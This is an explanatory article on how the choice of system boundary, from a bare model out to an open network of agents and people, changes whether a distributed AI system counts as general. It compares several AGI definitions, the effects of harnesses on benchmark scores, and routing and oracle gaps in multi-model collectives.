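# Drawing the system boundary when deciding whether a distributed AI system is general

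## What is a distributed AI system, and why does its boundary matter?

A distributed AI system is a set of AI models, software tools and sometimes people that work together on a task although different parties own or run them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at a human level or above across a wide range of cognitive tasks, though definitions differ on the details. To judge whether a distributed system is an AGI, an assessor must first decide what the system consists of, a problem that rarely arises for one program from one company. The system boundary separates the parts the assessor judges together from those treated as their surroundings. The same technology can pass or fail a test of generality depending on where the assessor draws this boundary.

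Companies already sell distributed AI systems. According to *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026), systems in which one AI agent manages several others are fast becoming the dominant design in business use. One of the paper's examples, Perplexity Computer, coordinates 19 specialised models through a central reasoning engine.

### The parts and their names

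The core of a distributed AI system is a model, a trained neural network that takes in text and often images and returns text. Here it is nearly always a large language model. The model cannot open a file, look up a share price or send an email by itself. To carry out such tasks, it needs a scaffold (or harness), which consists of the prompts, code, memory and tools that developers build around it. A tool is software that the model can call, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. The model and scaffold together make an agent. The UK AI Security Institute describes such an agent as a system that uses a base language model to reason through problems, plan, use tools and execute tasks.

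Much of the performance of coding products such as Claude Code and Codex comes from the scaffold, which keeps track of a project's files, runs the code that the model writes and feeds the errors back to the model. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) accordingly treats capability as a property of the scaffold as well as the model.

Larger systems also divide the work between an orchestrator and workers. The orchestrator is the model or program that splits up a task, hands out the pieces and combines the results. A worker is a model, tool or person that receives a piece. One technical reason for the split is to avoid what *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026) calls context pollution. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, and over a long job that space fills with leftovers from earlier steps. Each worker starts without those leftovers. But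 the orchestrator becomes a single point of failure for the whole system.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation as not only dividing up work but also transferring authority, responsibility and accountability. A person may delegate to an AI agent, and an agent may delegate to another agent or to a person. An agent may also pass work to a specialist model that has no significant agency of its own. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The term comes from economics, where the principal–agent problem is that whoever does the work may have different motives from whoever ordered it, and may withhold information.

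An assessor measures a system's breadth and depth. Breadth, or generality, is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a stated level of performance. Depth, or performance, is how well it does a task compared with skilled people. A chess engine has great depth but almost no breadth. Claims about AGI involve both, and the Levels of AGI framework from Google DeepMind researchers scores them separately.

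### One financial report, five boundaries

An analyst at a bank asks firm B for a financial report on a listed company. B's orchestrator is a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) made by company A. The orchestrator sends the listed company's filings to a document parser run by C, which returns the figures as a table. The orchestrator then sends the table to a code-running agent at D, which computes ratios and trends. Finally, the orchestrator writes a draft and passes it to a human checker whom B hires through marketplace E. The bank is the principal for the whole job, though C and D take their instructions from B and may never learn the bank exists.

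If somebody now asks "is it general?", the "it" has at least five candidates.

| Boundary | Inside the line | Outside, as surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | A's model, with text going in and text coming out | Every tool, agent and person |
| Model with built-in tools | A's model and the search and code tools that A supplies with it | B's scaffold, C, D and the checker |
| Orchestrator with the agents it calls | A's model, B's scaffold, C's parser and D's agent | The checker and the rest of the market |
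| That team with its people | All of the above and the checker from E | The rest of the market |
| Open network | Every agent, tool and person that the orchestrator could find and engage | The analyst and the bank, who set the task |

Suppose an assessor calls a system general if it performs as well as a skilled professional on five kinds of task: writing analysis, calculating over large tables, answering questions about this week's news, reading figures from badly scanned documents, and finding facts that can only be confirmed by phone. The results that follow are invented to illustrate the mechanism.

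The bare model passes only the written analysis, because it cannot run programs or look anything up. A's built-in tools add calculation and news, which raises its breadth from one kind of task to three. With those tools it can also read the bad scans, but it makes more mistakes than a professional would, so it fails that task on depth. Adding C's parser fixes this. The system passes the phone call only once the checker is included, so the verdict changes from no to yes at the fourth line. Since the checker is a person, that change is an awkward basis for a claim about artificial intelligence.

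Small changes can move the line at which the system first counts as general. If the assessor drops phone calls from the list, that happens at the third line. If A then releases a model that reads bad scans as well as a professional does, it happens at the second, and C's parser no longer affects the verdict. The choice of boundary therefore affects the verdict only when a narrow unit falls short and a wider one passes, or the reverse. The reverse can happen because each handoff can introduce errors. For example, if a parser loses a minus sign, D's calculations from the table will be wrong.

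If a sixth kind of task is added, such as advice on Brazilian tax law, nobody on B's team can do it, but somebody on a marketplace probably sells it. The potential breadth of the open network therefore includes whatever anyone offers there. B's orchestrator might still fail to find the right seller, brief it properly or recognise a bad answer.

The commercial product Sakana Fugu shows how much a system's apparent abilities can depend on where the boundary is drawn. Fugu appears to its user as a single model. In the faster of its two versions, a language model reads the request, and a small added component converts the model's internal state into a score for each frontier model in a pool. The highest-scoring model then handles the request. If the boundary includes only Fugu's own network, the system does no more than select a model. With the pool included, Sakana AI's figures show the Fugu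 family beating the other publicly accessible models of June 2026 across a range of tests, including software engineering and graduate-level science questions.

### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

In December 2025, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that the wider boundaries deserve more attention. Most safety research had assumed that AGI would arrive as one system from one developer. Their patchwork AGI hypothesis is that general capability may first appear in a group of agents, none of which is general alone.

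Agents can have complementary skills because they differ in training, tools and permissions. For example, a parsing agent and a code agent may together be able to complete a task that requires both filings and computation, even if neither could do it alone. Combining their skills requires delegation, in which some agent breaks the task into parts and assigns each part to an agent that can do it.

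A frontier model that can do everything costs more per request than most jobs are worth, and a cheaper specialist is often good enough. Buyers therefore spread their spending over many specialists, which gives developers a reason to improve the routing between them. *Invisible Orchestrators* also predicts that cost pressure will push businesses towards cheaper worker models. But outside agents have costs too. Tomašev and colleagues list the options open to an agent with a task: do it alone, use a sub-agent whose abilities it knows fully, use an outside agent that has earned trust, or try a new one. These options differ in price and in how confident the agent can be in them, and a large open network forms only if the last two are often worth it.

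Communication protocols reduce the work of connecting AI agents to tools and to each other. A protocol is a shared format that lets an agent call a tool or another agent that its developers never planned for, so combinations can arise that nobody designed. A well-known example is Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, an open standard from November 2024 for connecting AI systems to data sources. Without such standards, an engineer has to build each connection by hand.

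For this reason the hypothesis does not require a central orchestrator. B's model plays that role in the running example, but D's agent might buy data cleaning from a firm B has never heard of, and C's parser might call a translation service when a filing is in Korean. Agents can also pick up one another's finished work from a marketplace or a shared store without anyone having a plan for the whole system. Tomašev and his co-authors describe this form of AGI as a "state of affairs", a mature economy of agents, whereas most accounts describe AGI as an entity that somebody builds. A state of affairs has no release date or owner. It might come about gradually, or suddenly if a better router connects existing skills, and their monitoring proposals include watching for such jumps.

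Much of this appeared earlier in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), which proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). In this model, general intelligence consists of an expanding range of services, including the service of developing new ones. In the slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler says that "comprehensive" in CAIS plays the role that "general" plays in AGI.

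Drexler represents every possible task as a point in a high-dimensional space, where similar tasks lie close together. Each service is a tile that covers the tasks it can do, and a broader service is a larger tile. A request goes to the nearest suitable tile, much as a shop's search engine matches a query to a product. If a request falls into a gap, a slower and more expensive service builds a new tile to fill it. The tiles' total coverage does not depend on the size of any one tile, and Drexler concludes that broad, extensible and integrated services would already constitute general AI, with no single agent in charge.

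*Emergence is Overrated* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from evidence about human expertise. It argues that an "archipelago" of millions of expert modules, each supreme in a narrow field, would count as general intelligence even if neither a module nor any organising principle showed the emergent intelligence that rival accounts require.

Drexler wrote in 2019, when the networks that recognised faces, played Go and translated sentences were all separate. Single language models have since come to translate, write code and answer medical questions, work that then seemed to need hundreds of systems. This weakens any claim that generality has to come from many parts, though some still make it. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call agentic systems a necessary paradigm. They argue that real tasks are too varied for one learner to master efficiently, and that a system can route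 each task to an agent whose biases suit it. The patchwork hypothesis requires only that many parts could produce generality, and perhaps do so before a single model does.

Whether they could is open to doubt. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) considers an orchestrator that gives a task to *k* workers and selects among their outputs. If *H*ᵢ is the set of results that worker *i* can reach, the orchestrator can reach the union

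*H*(orchestrator) = *H*₁ ∪ *H*₂ ∪ … ∪ *H*ₖ.

The union may be much wider than any one *H*ᵢ, which is the patchwork idea, but it contains only what some worker could already do. The paper argues that orchestration does not raise any individual worker's ceiling, and that a stronger model still does better because it can complete tasks that no arrangement of weaker ones can. In the terms above, pooling adds breadth more readily than depth. However, the formula describes a choice among complete answers, and the bank's report differs because each worker supplies only a piece.

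Cosmos Institute's *Faster Horses* favours the patchwork view, but grants that permissions, accountability, compliance and budgeting make it easier for a firm to slot one agent into an existing workflow than to rebuild the workflow around a network. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) places coordination later, when agents that are each already AGI combine into something superintelligent, as generally intelligent people combine into firms. The two views are compatible, but only the patchwork view makes the existence of AGI depend on where the boundary is drawn.

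### What depends on the boundary

First, the choice of boundary affects whether anyone notices that a system has crossed a threshold. Company A tests its model with its own tools before release, B checks that the reports come out right, C tests its parser on documents, and D tests its agent on code. Each may correctly find that its own part is below the level of AGI, and none has an obvious reason to run a broad test on the combination, because none sells it as a general system. Even if one did, the results would soon be out of date. Sakana AI, for example, advertises that new models can join Fugu's pool as they are released. Customers can also exclude particular models or providers without retraining, so two customers of the same product may be using systems with different abilities.

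The choice of boundary also affects who is responsible for a failure. Suppose the published report overstates revenue because C's parser misread a column, D's agent computed with the wrong figure and the checker missed it. The system failed if the boundary encloses the whole team, which B assembled, but not if it encloses only A's model, which worked properly from bad input. Long chains of agents make this problem worse. Tomašev and colleagues borrow from management theory the "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. They warn that when every agent in a chain has a wide zone, small misunderstandings of what the principal wanted pass all the way down the chain. The patchwork paper draws on corporate law for a remedy, since courts can hold a firm liable as a single entity without apportioning blame among its employees. That might suit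 B's team, but the open network has no firm to hold liable.

The boundary also determines what gets tested, and most public evidence currently covers narrowly drawn systems. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used agents, found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of them, although nearly all 30 use models from just three families (GPT, Claude and Gemini). According to the AI Agent Index website, the developers of 25 agents disclose no internal safety results, and 23 agents have had no third-party testing. Leon Staufer, who led the survey, says in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that many developers concentrate on the underlying language model, while behaviour critical to safety comes from the agent's planning, tools, memory and policies. Developers may run tests that they never publish. But the index covers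 individual products, and B's service has a wider boundary, since it includes parts from three other firms and a person from a fourth.

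## Which unit do definitions of general AI assess?

Most definitions of AGI specify what a system must be able to do, but not what counts as the system. They refer to "a machine", "an AI" or "systems" and leave the assessor to decide what those words cover. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) identifies three hidden parameters in phrases such as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. It does not list another hidden parameter, which system is being assessed. The preprint also sorts definitions by their "unit of achievement", but this refers to what counts as success (finished tasks, replaced labour, or a profile of mental abilities), not to which system must achieve it.

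Few authors discuss boundaries directly, so readers usually have to infer the unit from the authors' examples, their testing rules and what they exclude.

### A grid with room for collectives

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the Levels of AGI framework in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), which they have since revised. The framework classifies AI systems by their level of performance and by whether they are narrow or general. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

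| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, as rated in 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None listed |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None listed |
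| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None listed |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold | None listed |

To earn a level in the general column, a system must perform at that level on most cognitive tasks. The percentiles refer only to people who have the relevant skill, so an assessor would compare a system's English prose only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Morris and colleagues do not specify how many tasks count as "most", but they expect a very high share, though probably not all. Todd writes in *Do we already have AGI?* that the 2025 revision still placed the models of its day at the emerging level. Neither the original rating nor the revised one covers the much stronger models of 2026.

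The first of the framework's six principles is to judge capabilities, not processes. Morris and colleagues use it to exclude consciousness and human-like understanding from the definition, and they do not discuss networks of agents. The principle still applies to networks, because if how a system arrives at its answers is irrelevant, so is whether one neural network or forty firms produced them.

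The framework lists Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay, as "General Non-AI". This suggests that the grid can hold a collective, because the marketplace as a whole is classed as general. The entry is in the bottom row because people do the work. The grid has no cell for a mixture of humans and AI, such as B's AI team with its human checker.

Other parts of the framework fit a collective less well. Morris and colleagues make metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) a condition of generality, and one of the skills they list under it is knowing when to ask a human for help. This presupposes that the helper is outside the system. Suppose B's orchestrator realises that it cannot confirm a fact and passes the question to the checker. If the checker is outside the boundary, the orchestrator has shown the skill. Widening the boundary to include the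 checker lets the system be credited with the phone call, but the orchestrator's message then becomes internal and no longer counts as evidence of metacognition.

Another principle is to assess a system's potential, so showing that it can do the tasks is enough, even if it hasn't been deployed. This is a sensible way to keep legal and social obstacles out of the definition for a single model, but it is much harder to apply to an open network, because the network's potential includes combinations of agents that nobody has yet connected.

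The framework grades autonomy on a separate scale, which runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. At the "expert" stage, the AI drives the work while a human gives guidance or performs subtasks. This describes B's arrangement with the checker quite well. Because autonomy is graded separately, working with people does not by itself lower a system's AGI level. But Morris and colleagues mainly have in mind a capable system that people choose to supervise, whereas B's system cannot make the phone call without the checker.

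The framework also leaves open whether a benchmark should allow tools, including AI-powered ones, "as an aid to human performance". The tools in question are those used by the people the AI is compared with. In the framework's example, comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has no modern safety aids would be uninformative. The framework gives no rule on which tools the AI itself may use in the test.

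### One well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. Three of them cover learned skills and knowledge (mathematics, literacy and general knowledge), and another three cover memory (holding information in mind, storing it for the long term and retrieving it later). The other four are on-the-spot reasoning, vision, hearing and speed. Each of the ten is worth 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

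GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both got zero for storing new long-term memories. These scores are now dated, but no official ones have replaced them. Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only those two models in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still uses the original table.

Hendrycks and colleagues state that their definition is about human-level AI and not "economy-level AI". Their standard is what well-educated individuals can commonly do, not the combined knowledge and skills of all such people. This sets how capable a system must be, but it does not exclude collectives. A group of AI agents could in principle sit the tests meant for one adult, and these would be easier for it than tests of everything an economy can do. However, a large network would lose the advantage of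 access to specialists, because the tests leave out specialised know-how. If B's orchestrator found a specialist in Brazilian tax law, for example, B's score would not change.

The larger obstacle for a patchwork is what Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions", where a system uses a strong ability to make up for a missing one. For example, a model that cannot store new memories can reread a very long text at every step, and one that misremembers facts can search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues regard both as workarounds that create a brittle illusion of generality. Long contexts are expensive and fail when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience, and search fetches facts without giving the model a lasting memory.

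Their choice of tests follows from this. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, and Laura Hiscott describe a benchmark for false recall that asks highly specific questions without letting the model use the internet. They report that GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30% of the questions. With a search engine it would presumably have done much better, but the assessor would have learned little about its memory.

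By this standard, A's search tool doesn't count as memory, and C's parser shouldn't count as sight. Another result from Khoja and Hiscott shows how much difference a parser could make. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test made of visual puzzles, the top models of 2025 scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as text descriptions instead of images, which moved them from below most people to above most. A parser that accurately described the pictures could therefore take the combination past most people without improving the model's own vision. An assessor with a wide boundary would record strong visual reasoning, while one who follows Hendrycks and colleagues would record a contortion.

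The definition thus fits the bare model best, though not exactly. Hendrycks and colleagues would accept a separate memory module, such as a small set of added weights that keeps changing as the model gains experience. They also tested GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode, in which OpenAI's software chooses between a quick model and a slower reasoning model, so the 57% score reflects the performance of more than one network.

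Their distinction between parts that supply an ability and parts that disguise its absence is hard to draw without looking inside the system. Much of their case against search and long contexts is that these work badly over long periods. If a searchable store of past work performed as well as an updating memory for months, the remaining objection would be to how it works, which is the kind of consideration that Morris and colleagues set aside. The two definitions therefore disagree about whether a system that works around a missing ability well enough counts as having it, and this is most of what has to be settled for a system made of many suppliers' parts.

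### The model or the whole system

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that shares three authors with *Levels of AGI*, contains the clearest statement about the unit. It proposes testing a system on ten faculties, such as perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and giving the same tests to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The resulting profile shows, for each faculty, the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms.

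They recommend testing the system as a whole, "including any built-in tools or modules", and note that such a system may call other AI systems. This is partly because developers often do not disclose how their products work inside, and the components may not be separable. They also point out that a score for an isolated model would not represent how the product performs in use. They do not think modularity disqualifies a system, since the human brain also has distinct, interconnected parts. The brain comparison fits A's own search tool better than D's agent, which may be working for B's competitors at the same time.

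Burnell and colleagues concede that the approach makes a model's assessed intelligence depend on the harness around it, which is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a test of memory for historical events, the test measures its search ability instead. They leave such cases to be settled test by test, but require at minimum that the people in the comparison group have the same tools as the AI.

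At least for their own protocol, this answers the question about human aids that Levels of AGI left open. The rule works well for a calculator but becomes odd as the boundary widens. If an assessor tests B's orchestrator together with C's parser and D's agent, the human participants should get the parser and the agent too, and the remaining difference is mostly how well each side manages them. If the whole open network is a shared tool, a participant could hand the entire task to an agent as good as the one under test, and the assessor would learn very little about either side from the comparison.

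Even a single company's model can score very differently depending on its harness. ARC-AGI-3 places an AI in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and the AI must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The same model scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, and the cost fell from $26,000 to $19,000.

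Greater reasoning effort does not explain the gap. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% inside the adapter with reasoning effort set to none. OpenAI had already found the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how Sol's scores tripled when the model retained its reasoning and compressed its history. Much of the press then compared Astra's 99.9% in the adapter with Sol's 7.8% in the standard harness, and TNW admits that its own launch coverage did too.

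Both Astra figures are correct, but they describe different units. Burnell and colleagues' argument supports 99.9% if customers normally use the model with those functions switched on. Hendrycks and colleagues might see compressed history as another workaround for missing long-term memory. ARC Prize publishes both figures and names the harness. This seems the most useful practice, because readers can then choose the boundary that suits their question.

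Public claims about AGI are rarely so careful. After Astra's release in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. It also warns against crediting one system with another's work. Within days of these remarks, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an unreleased model stronger than Astra produced the proof, which Astra then formalised and checked. The work bears on what OpenAI's systems can do together, but only the formalising and checking count as evidence that Astra is general.

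### Degrees of generality, and definitions by economic value

The two columns of the Levels of AGI grid leave no room for degrees of generality. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel argue that generality does come in degrees, and they offer a finer scale. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, set five grades above a null value:

- G.1, one specific task, such as a single game
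- G.2, a closely related set of tasks, such as board games
- G.3, several domains that draw on different cognitive abilities
- G.4, the majority of human cognitive domains
- G.5, the entire suite of human cognitive tasks

They rate deployed configurations, not bare models. Their examples include ChatGPT-3.5 as a stand-alone chatbot and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with tool use)", where the model and its tools share one profile. Claude with tools scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy, impact on the environment and complexity of goals, but both get G.3 on the fourth scale, generality. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of tools. It does show that G.3 is wide enough for a system to gain several new kinds of task, as A's model does in the running example when it gets search and code, without moving up a grade.

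Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that the profile of one underlying model may vary greatly with its scaffold and environment. They also ask when one agent becomes a different agent, but do not answer beyond arguing that each deployment should be reassessed regularly.

Economic definitions set a looser boundary. OpenAI's 2018 charter, which Morris and colleagues quote, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The plural "systems" could mean that each system must outperform people at most of this work, or that the systems must do so between them, in which case a patchwork would qualify. B's full team is hard to describe as "highly autonomous", since the service cannot finish without its checker. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff a five-stage ladder: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and "organizations",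 meaning AI that can do the work of an organisation. The top stage compares AI with a collective but does not specify whether the AI must be a single system.

Other tests measure results in money. Mustafa Suleyman's "modern Turing test", which Morris and colleagues also review, would give an AI $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1 million. An AI could hardly do this without buying goods and services from others, so the test rewards skill in using a market but credits the result to the AI alone. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They object that narrow products such as the iPhone earn billions too. Profit also measures a company rather than an AI, since it depends on the company's staff, brand and other products as well as its models.

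### What "built-in" means when nobody built the whole

None of these authors had B's financial report in mind, so placing their definitions on its five boundaries takes some interpretation.

| Definition | Closest boundary | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI, by Morris and colleagues | No single one; any boundary that contains only AI could qualify | Capabilities count and processes do not |
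| The ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues | Bare model, plus any true memory module | Search and long context can hide a missing ability |
| The ten faculties of Burnell and colleagues | Model with built-in tools; possibly the orchestrator with the agents it calls | The test covers the whole system, including built-in calls to other AI systems |
| The five grades of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Whichever configuration somebody deploys | The scaffold changes the profile |
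| OpenAI's charter | Any sufficiently autonomous system or group of systems | "Highly autonomous systems", in the plural |

The entry for Burnell and colleagues is the least settled because it depends heavily on what "built-in" means. The meaning is clear for a product from one company. A supplies search and code tools with its model, so those are built in. B, however, sells a service in which C's parser and D's agent come as standard. To the bank, they are as much a part of the product as the model is, while A sees them as things a customer has attached.

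Burnell and colleagues' reasons for testing whole systems do not resolve this, because they give B different boundaries. One reason is that components cannot be separated, but an engineer at B could disconnect either C or D and test the rest, which would put both outside the boundary. The other is to learn how the system performs in use, which would put both inside, since every report passes through them. The two reasons usually agree for a sealed product from one developer, which may be why Burnell and colleagues do not have to choose between them.

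When a system's internal structure is secret, an assessor who means to test a bare model may unknowingly test a collective. With a product like Sakana Fugu, an assessor who sees only the output text cannot tell whether the score belongs to a single model or to a collective.

In the open network, the word loses most of its meaning. B's orchestrator can call an agent that B had not heard of that morning, through a connection nobody built in advance, so tests on different days may cover different parts. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's advice to reappraise each deployment is sound for a product that changes a few times a year, but it is harder to follow for a network that assembles a new team for every job, where a deployment may last only an afternoon.

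An assessor could replace "built-in" with a criterion that is easier to check. One option is to count everything the orchestrator can call without further permission from the customer. This works for a closed product, but in the open network it would include most of the market. Another option is to count everything the seller of the service has contracted to provide. This includes C and D but excludes unaffiliated providers on the marketplace, and an auditor could verify it from B's contracts. But B also hires the human checker, so this rule would count a person as part of the AI system being assessed.

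## What happens when breadth and depth are scored for a collective?

An assessor can describe a collective using a table with one row per member and one column per task domain. Each cell holds a success rate *s*(*m*, *d*), the share of tasks from domain *d* that member *m* completes to a stated standard. A member's depth in a domain is its success rate there, and its breadth is the number of domains in which that rate reaches a pass mark. Ordinary testing is enough to fill in the members' rows, but it is harder to decide what to write in a final row for the collective as a whole.

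One candidate is the best-member envelope, which takes the highest figure in each column:

envelope(*d*) = the maximum of *s*(*m*, *d*) over all members *m*.

One candidate for the collective's score is the envelope, the score it would get if every task went to the member best at it. The other is the achieved score, the share of tasks that the collective completes with its real routing, handoffs and errors. An assessor can calculate the envelope from separate tests of the members, but measuring the achieved score requires testing the collective as a whole.

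### Five specialists and a router

In an invented example, five specialists cover ten domains, two each, and the pass mark is 70%. Each specialist succeeds 90% of the time in its own two domains and 30% of the time elsewhere, so each passes only two domains and none is general. The envelope, which takes the best specialist's score in each domain, is 90% in every domain, so it passes all ten.

Now suppose a router sends each task to one specialist and picks the right one with probability *q*. The collective's success rate is

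0.9*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.6*q*,

which reaches 70% when *q* is two thirds. Because *q* is the same in every domain here, the collective passes everywhere above that point and nowhere below it. With a router that is right 66% of the time, the collective passes no domains, fewer than any of its own members. At 67% it passes all ten. Real routers are better in some domains than in others, so breadth would usually rise one column at a time, but the example shows how a modest improvement in routing could produce the sudden jump that Tomašev and colleagues want monitors to watch for.

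At *q* = 0.9, single tasks succeed 84% of the time. Many jobs, like B's financial report, consist of several steps, and a mistake at one step spoils the rest. If a task takes five steps in a row, and errors are independent and uncorrected, the collective succeeds 0.84⁵ ≈ 42% of the time. Even with a perfect router, it would succeed only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. To reach 70% over five steps, each step would have to succeed 93% of the time, which no specialist here can do. An envelope built from single-step tasks can therefore greatly overstate how well the collective handles longer work. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reviews research that shows a similar pattern in real teams. Teams tend to help on tasks that split into parallel pieces, but communication overhead and coordination errors can hurt their performance on tightly linked sequences.

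### How far real collectives fall below the envelope

Routing researchers usually compare a router with an "oracle", which counts a question as solved if any model in the pool answered it correctly. The oracle's score is at least as high as the score from using the best model for each domain, because the best model can change from question to question within a domain.

Lee (2026) measured this difference in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*. Fourteen recent models each answered 294 questions of seven types, twice, and Lee counted an answer only if it was right both times. The best single model got 245 and the oracle got 274. A fixed seven-entry table that sent each type of question to the model best at that type got 266, recovering 21 of the 29 questions that separate the best model from the oracle. Lee fitted the table to the same questions used to score it, so 266 is probably optimistic.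 Each type also came from a single source, which makes the types unusually easy to tell apart. Still, the result suggests that *q* can be high when a request makes its domain obvious.

Choosing well within a domain is much harder. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, and even the best router on each fell 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points short of the oracle. The leading methods scored almost the same, and a simple one that looks up similar past questions was among the top two on every benchmark. Lu and colleagues argue that routers fall short because they mostly learn which models are good on average, and so miss the questions that only a few models can answer. On one benchmark, those questions made up 13% of the total but 64% of the gap. Combining ten times as much training data with better methods of reading the question added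 only 1.24 points on average.

A collective can instead let several members answer and choose afterwards. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), four leading models of that year proposed answers to graduate-level science questions and voted. At least one model was right 95.5% of the time, but the group's final answer was right only 87.4% of the time. The best model alone scored 85.9%, and the difference between it and the group was not statistically significant. One question was about how many of six stars a certain instrument could detect. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the four on this benchmark, took into account that one star was bright enough to saturate the detector. The other three models did not, and the group chose a wrong answer. The 95.5% figure still counts that question as correct.

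The gap is wider with smaller models. *OrchSLM* (Zhang and Yao, 2026) tested seven small models that answered independently, with a router choosing among their answers based on each model's reliability and how far the models agreed. The gap was about 6 points on two mathematics benchmarks, 20 on a broad test of many subjects, and 35 on graduate-level science.

| Study and test | Best single model | Achieved by the collective | At least one member right |
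|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, seven types of question | 83.3% | 89.1%, with a fixed table | 93.2% |
| Tian and colleagues, graduate-level science | 85.9% | 87.4% | 95.5% |
| Zhang and Yao, many subjects | 61.6% | 64.0% | 84.2% |
| Zhang and Yao, graduate-level science | 40.2% | 43.3% | 78.5% |

Lee's achieved figure is lower than the 266 questions above because the table that Lee adopted also took cost into account.

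Collectives can also score below their best member. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) let teams of four models discuss problems freely for four rounds and then vote. On five benchmarks, the teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% worse than their best member, in relative terms. Telling a team which member was the expert did not close the gap, because the teams tended to compromise between the expert's view and the other members' views.

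Part of the distance to an oracle is luck. Models answer with some randomness, so every extra member is also another try. Chen (2026), in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, separated the two effects by collecting 30 answers from each of three models to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. If *p* is a model's chance of solving a given problem, the best that a router choosing one model can expect is the largest *p* in the pool. The chance that at least one of several independent models succeeds is higher:

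1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃).

Averaged over the problems, the best single model scored 96.1%, ideal selection 97.4% and the union of all three 98.0%. Asking the best model three times did almost as well as asking each of the three models once, so the union's higher score is weak evidence that the models have complementary skills.

Luck contributes more to an oracle gap when the members are similar. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban, 2026) tested five versions of one model, trained with different random seeds, and reproduced 0.096 of an oracle gap of 0.113 without assuming any real specialisation. Lu and colleagues tested nine different models and found that about 93% of the gap remained when they replaced each single answer with the majority of ten. An assessor should therefore repeat each test before crediting a collective with complementary skills,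 especially if its members are closely related models.

Opinions differ on what the rest of the gap means. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) treats a corrected version of the oracle as the limit of what a pool can do, and calculates that it would make 54% fewer errors than the best single model. With ten attempts and a free, perfect judge to choose among them, the reduction would be 82%. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) replies, in effect, that an oracle gap proves only that right answers exist somewhere in the pool. There may be no rule that can identify them in advance, although one router's failure does not prove that all would fail. This objection is strong for claims about AGI, because even an assessor who follows the Levels of AGI principle of judging potential should want evidence that some router can reach the score.

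### Averages that penalise weak domains

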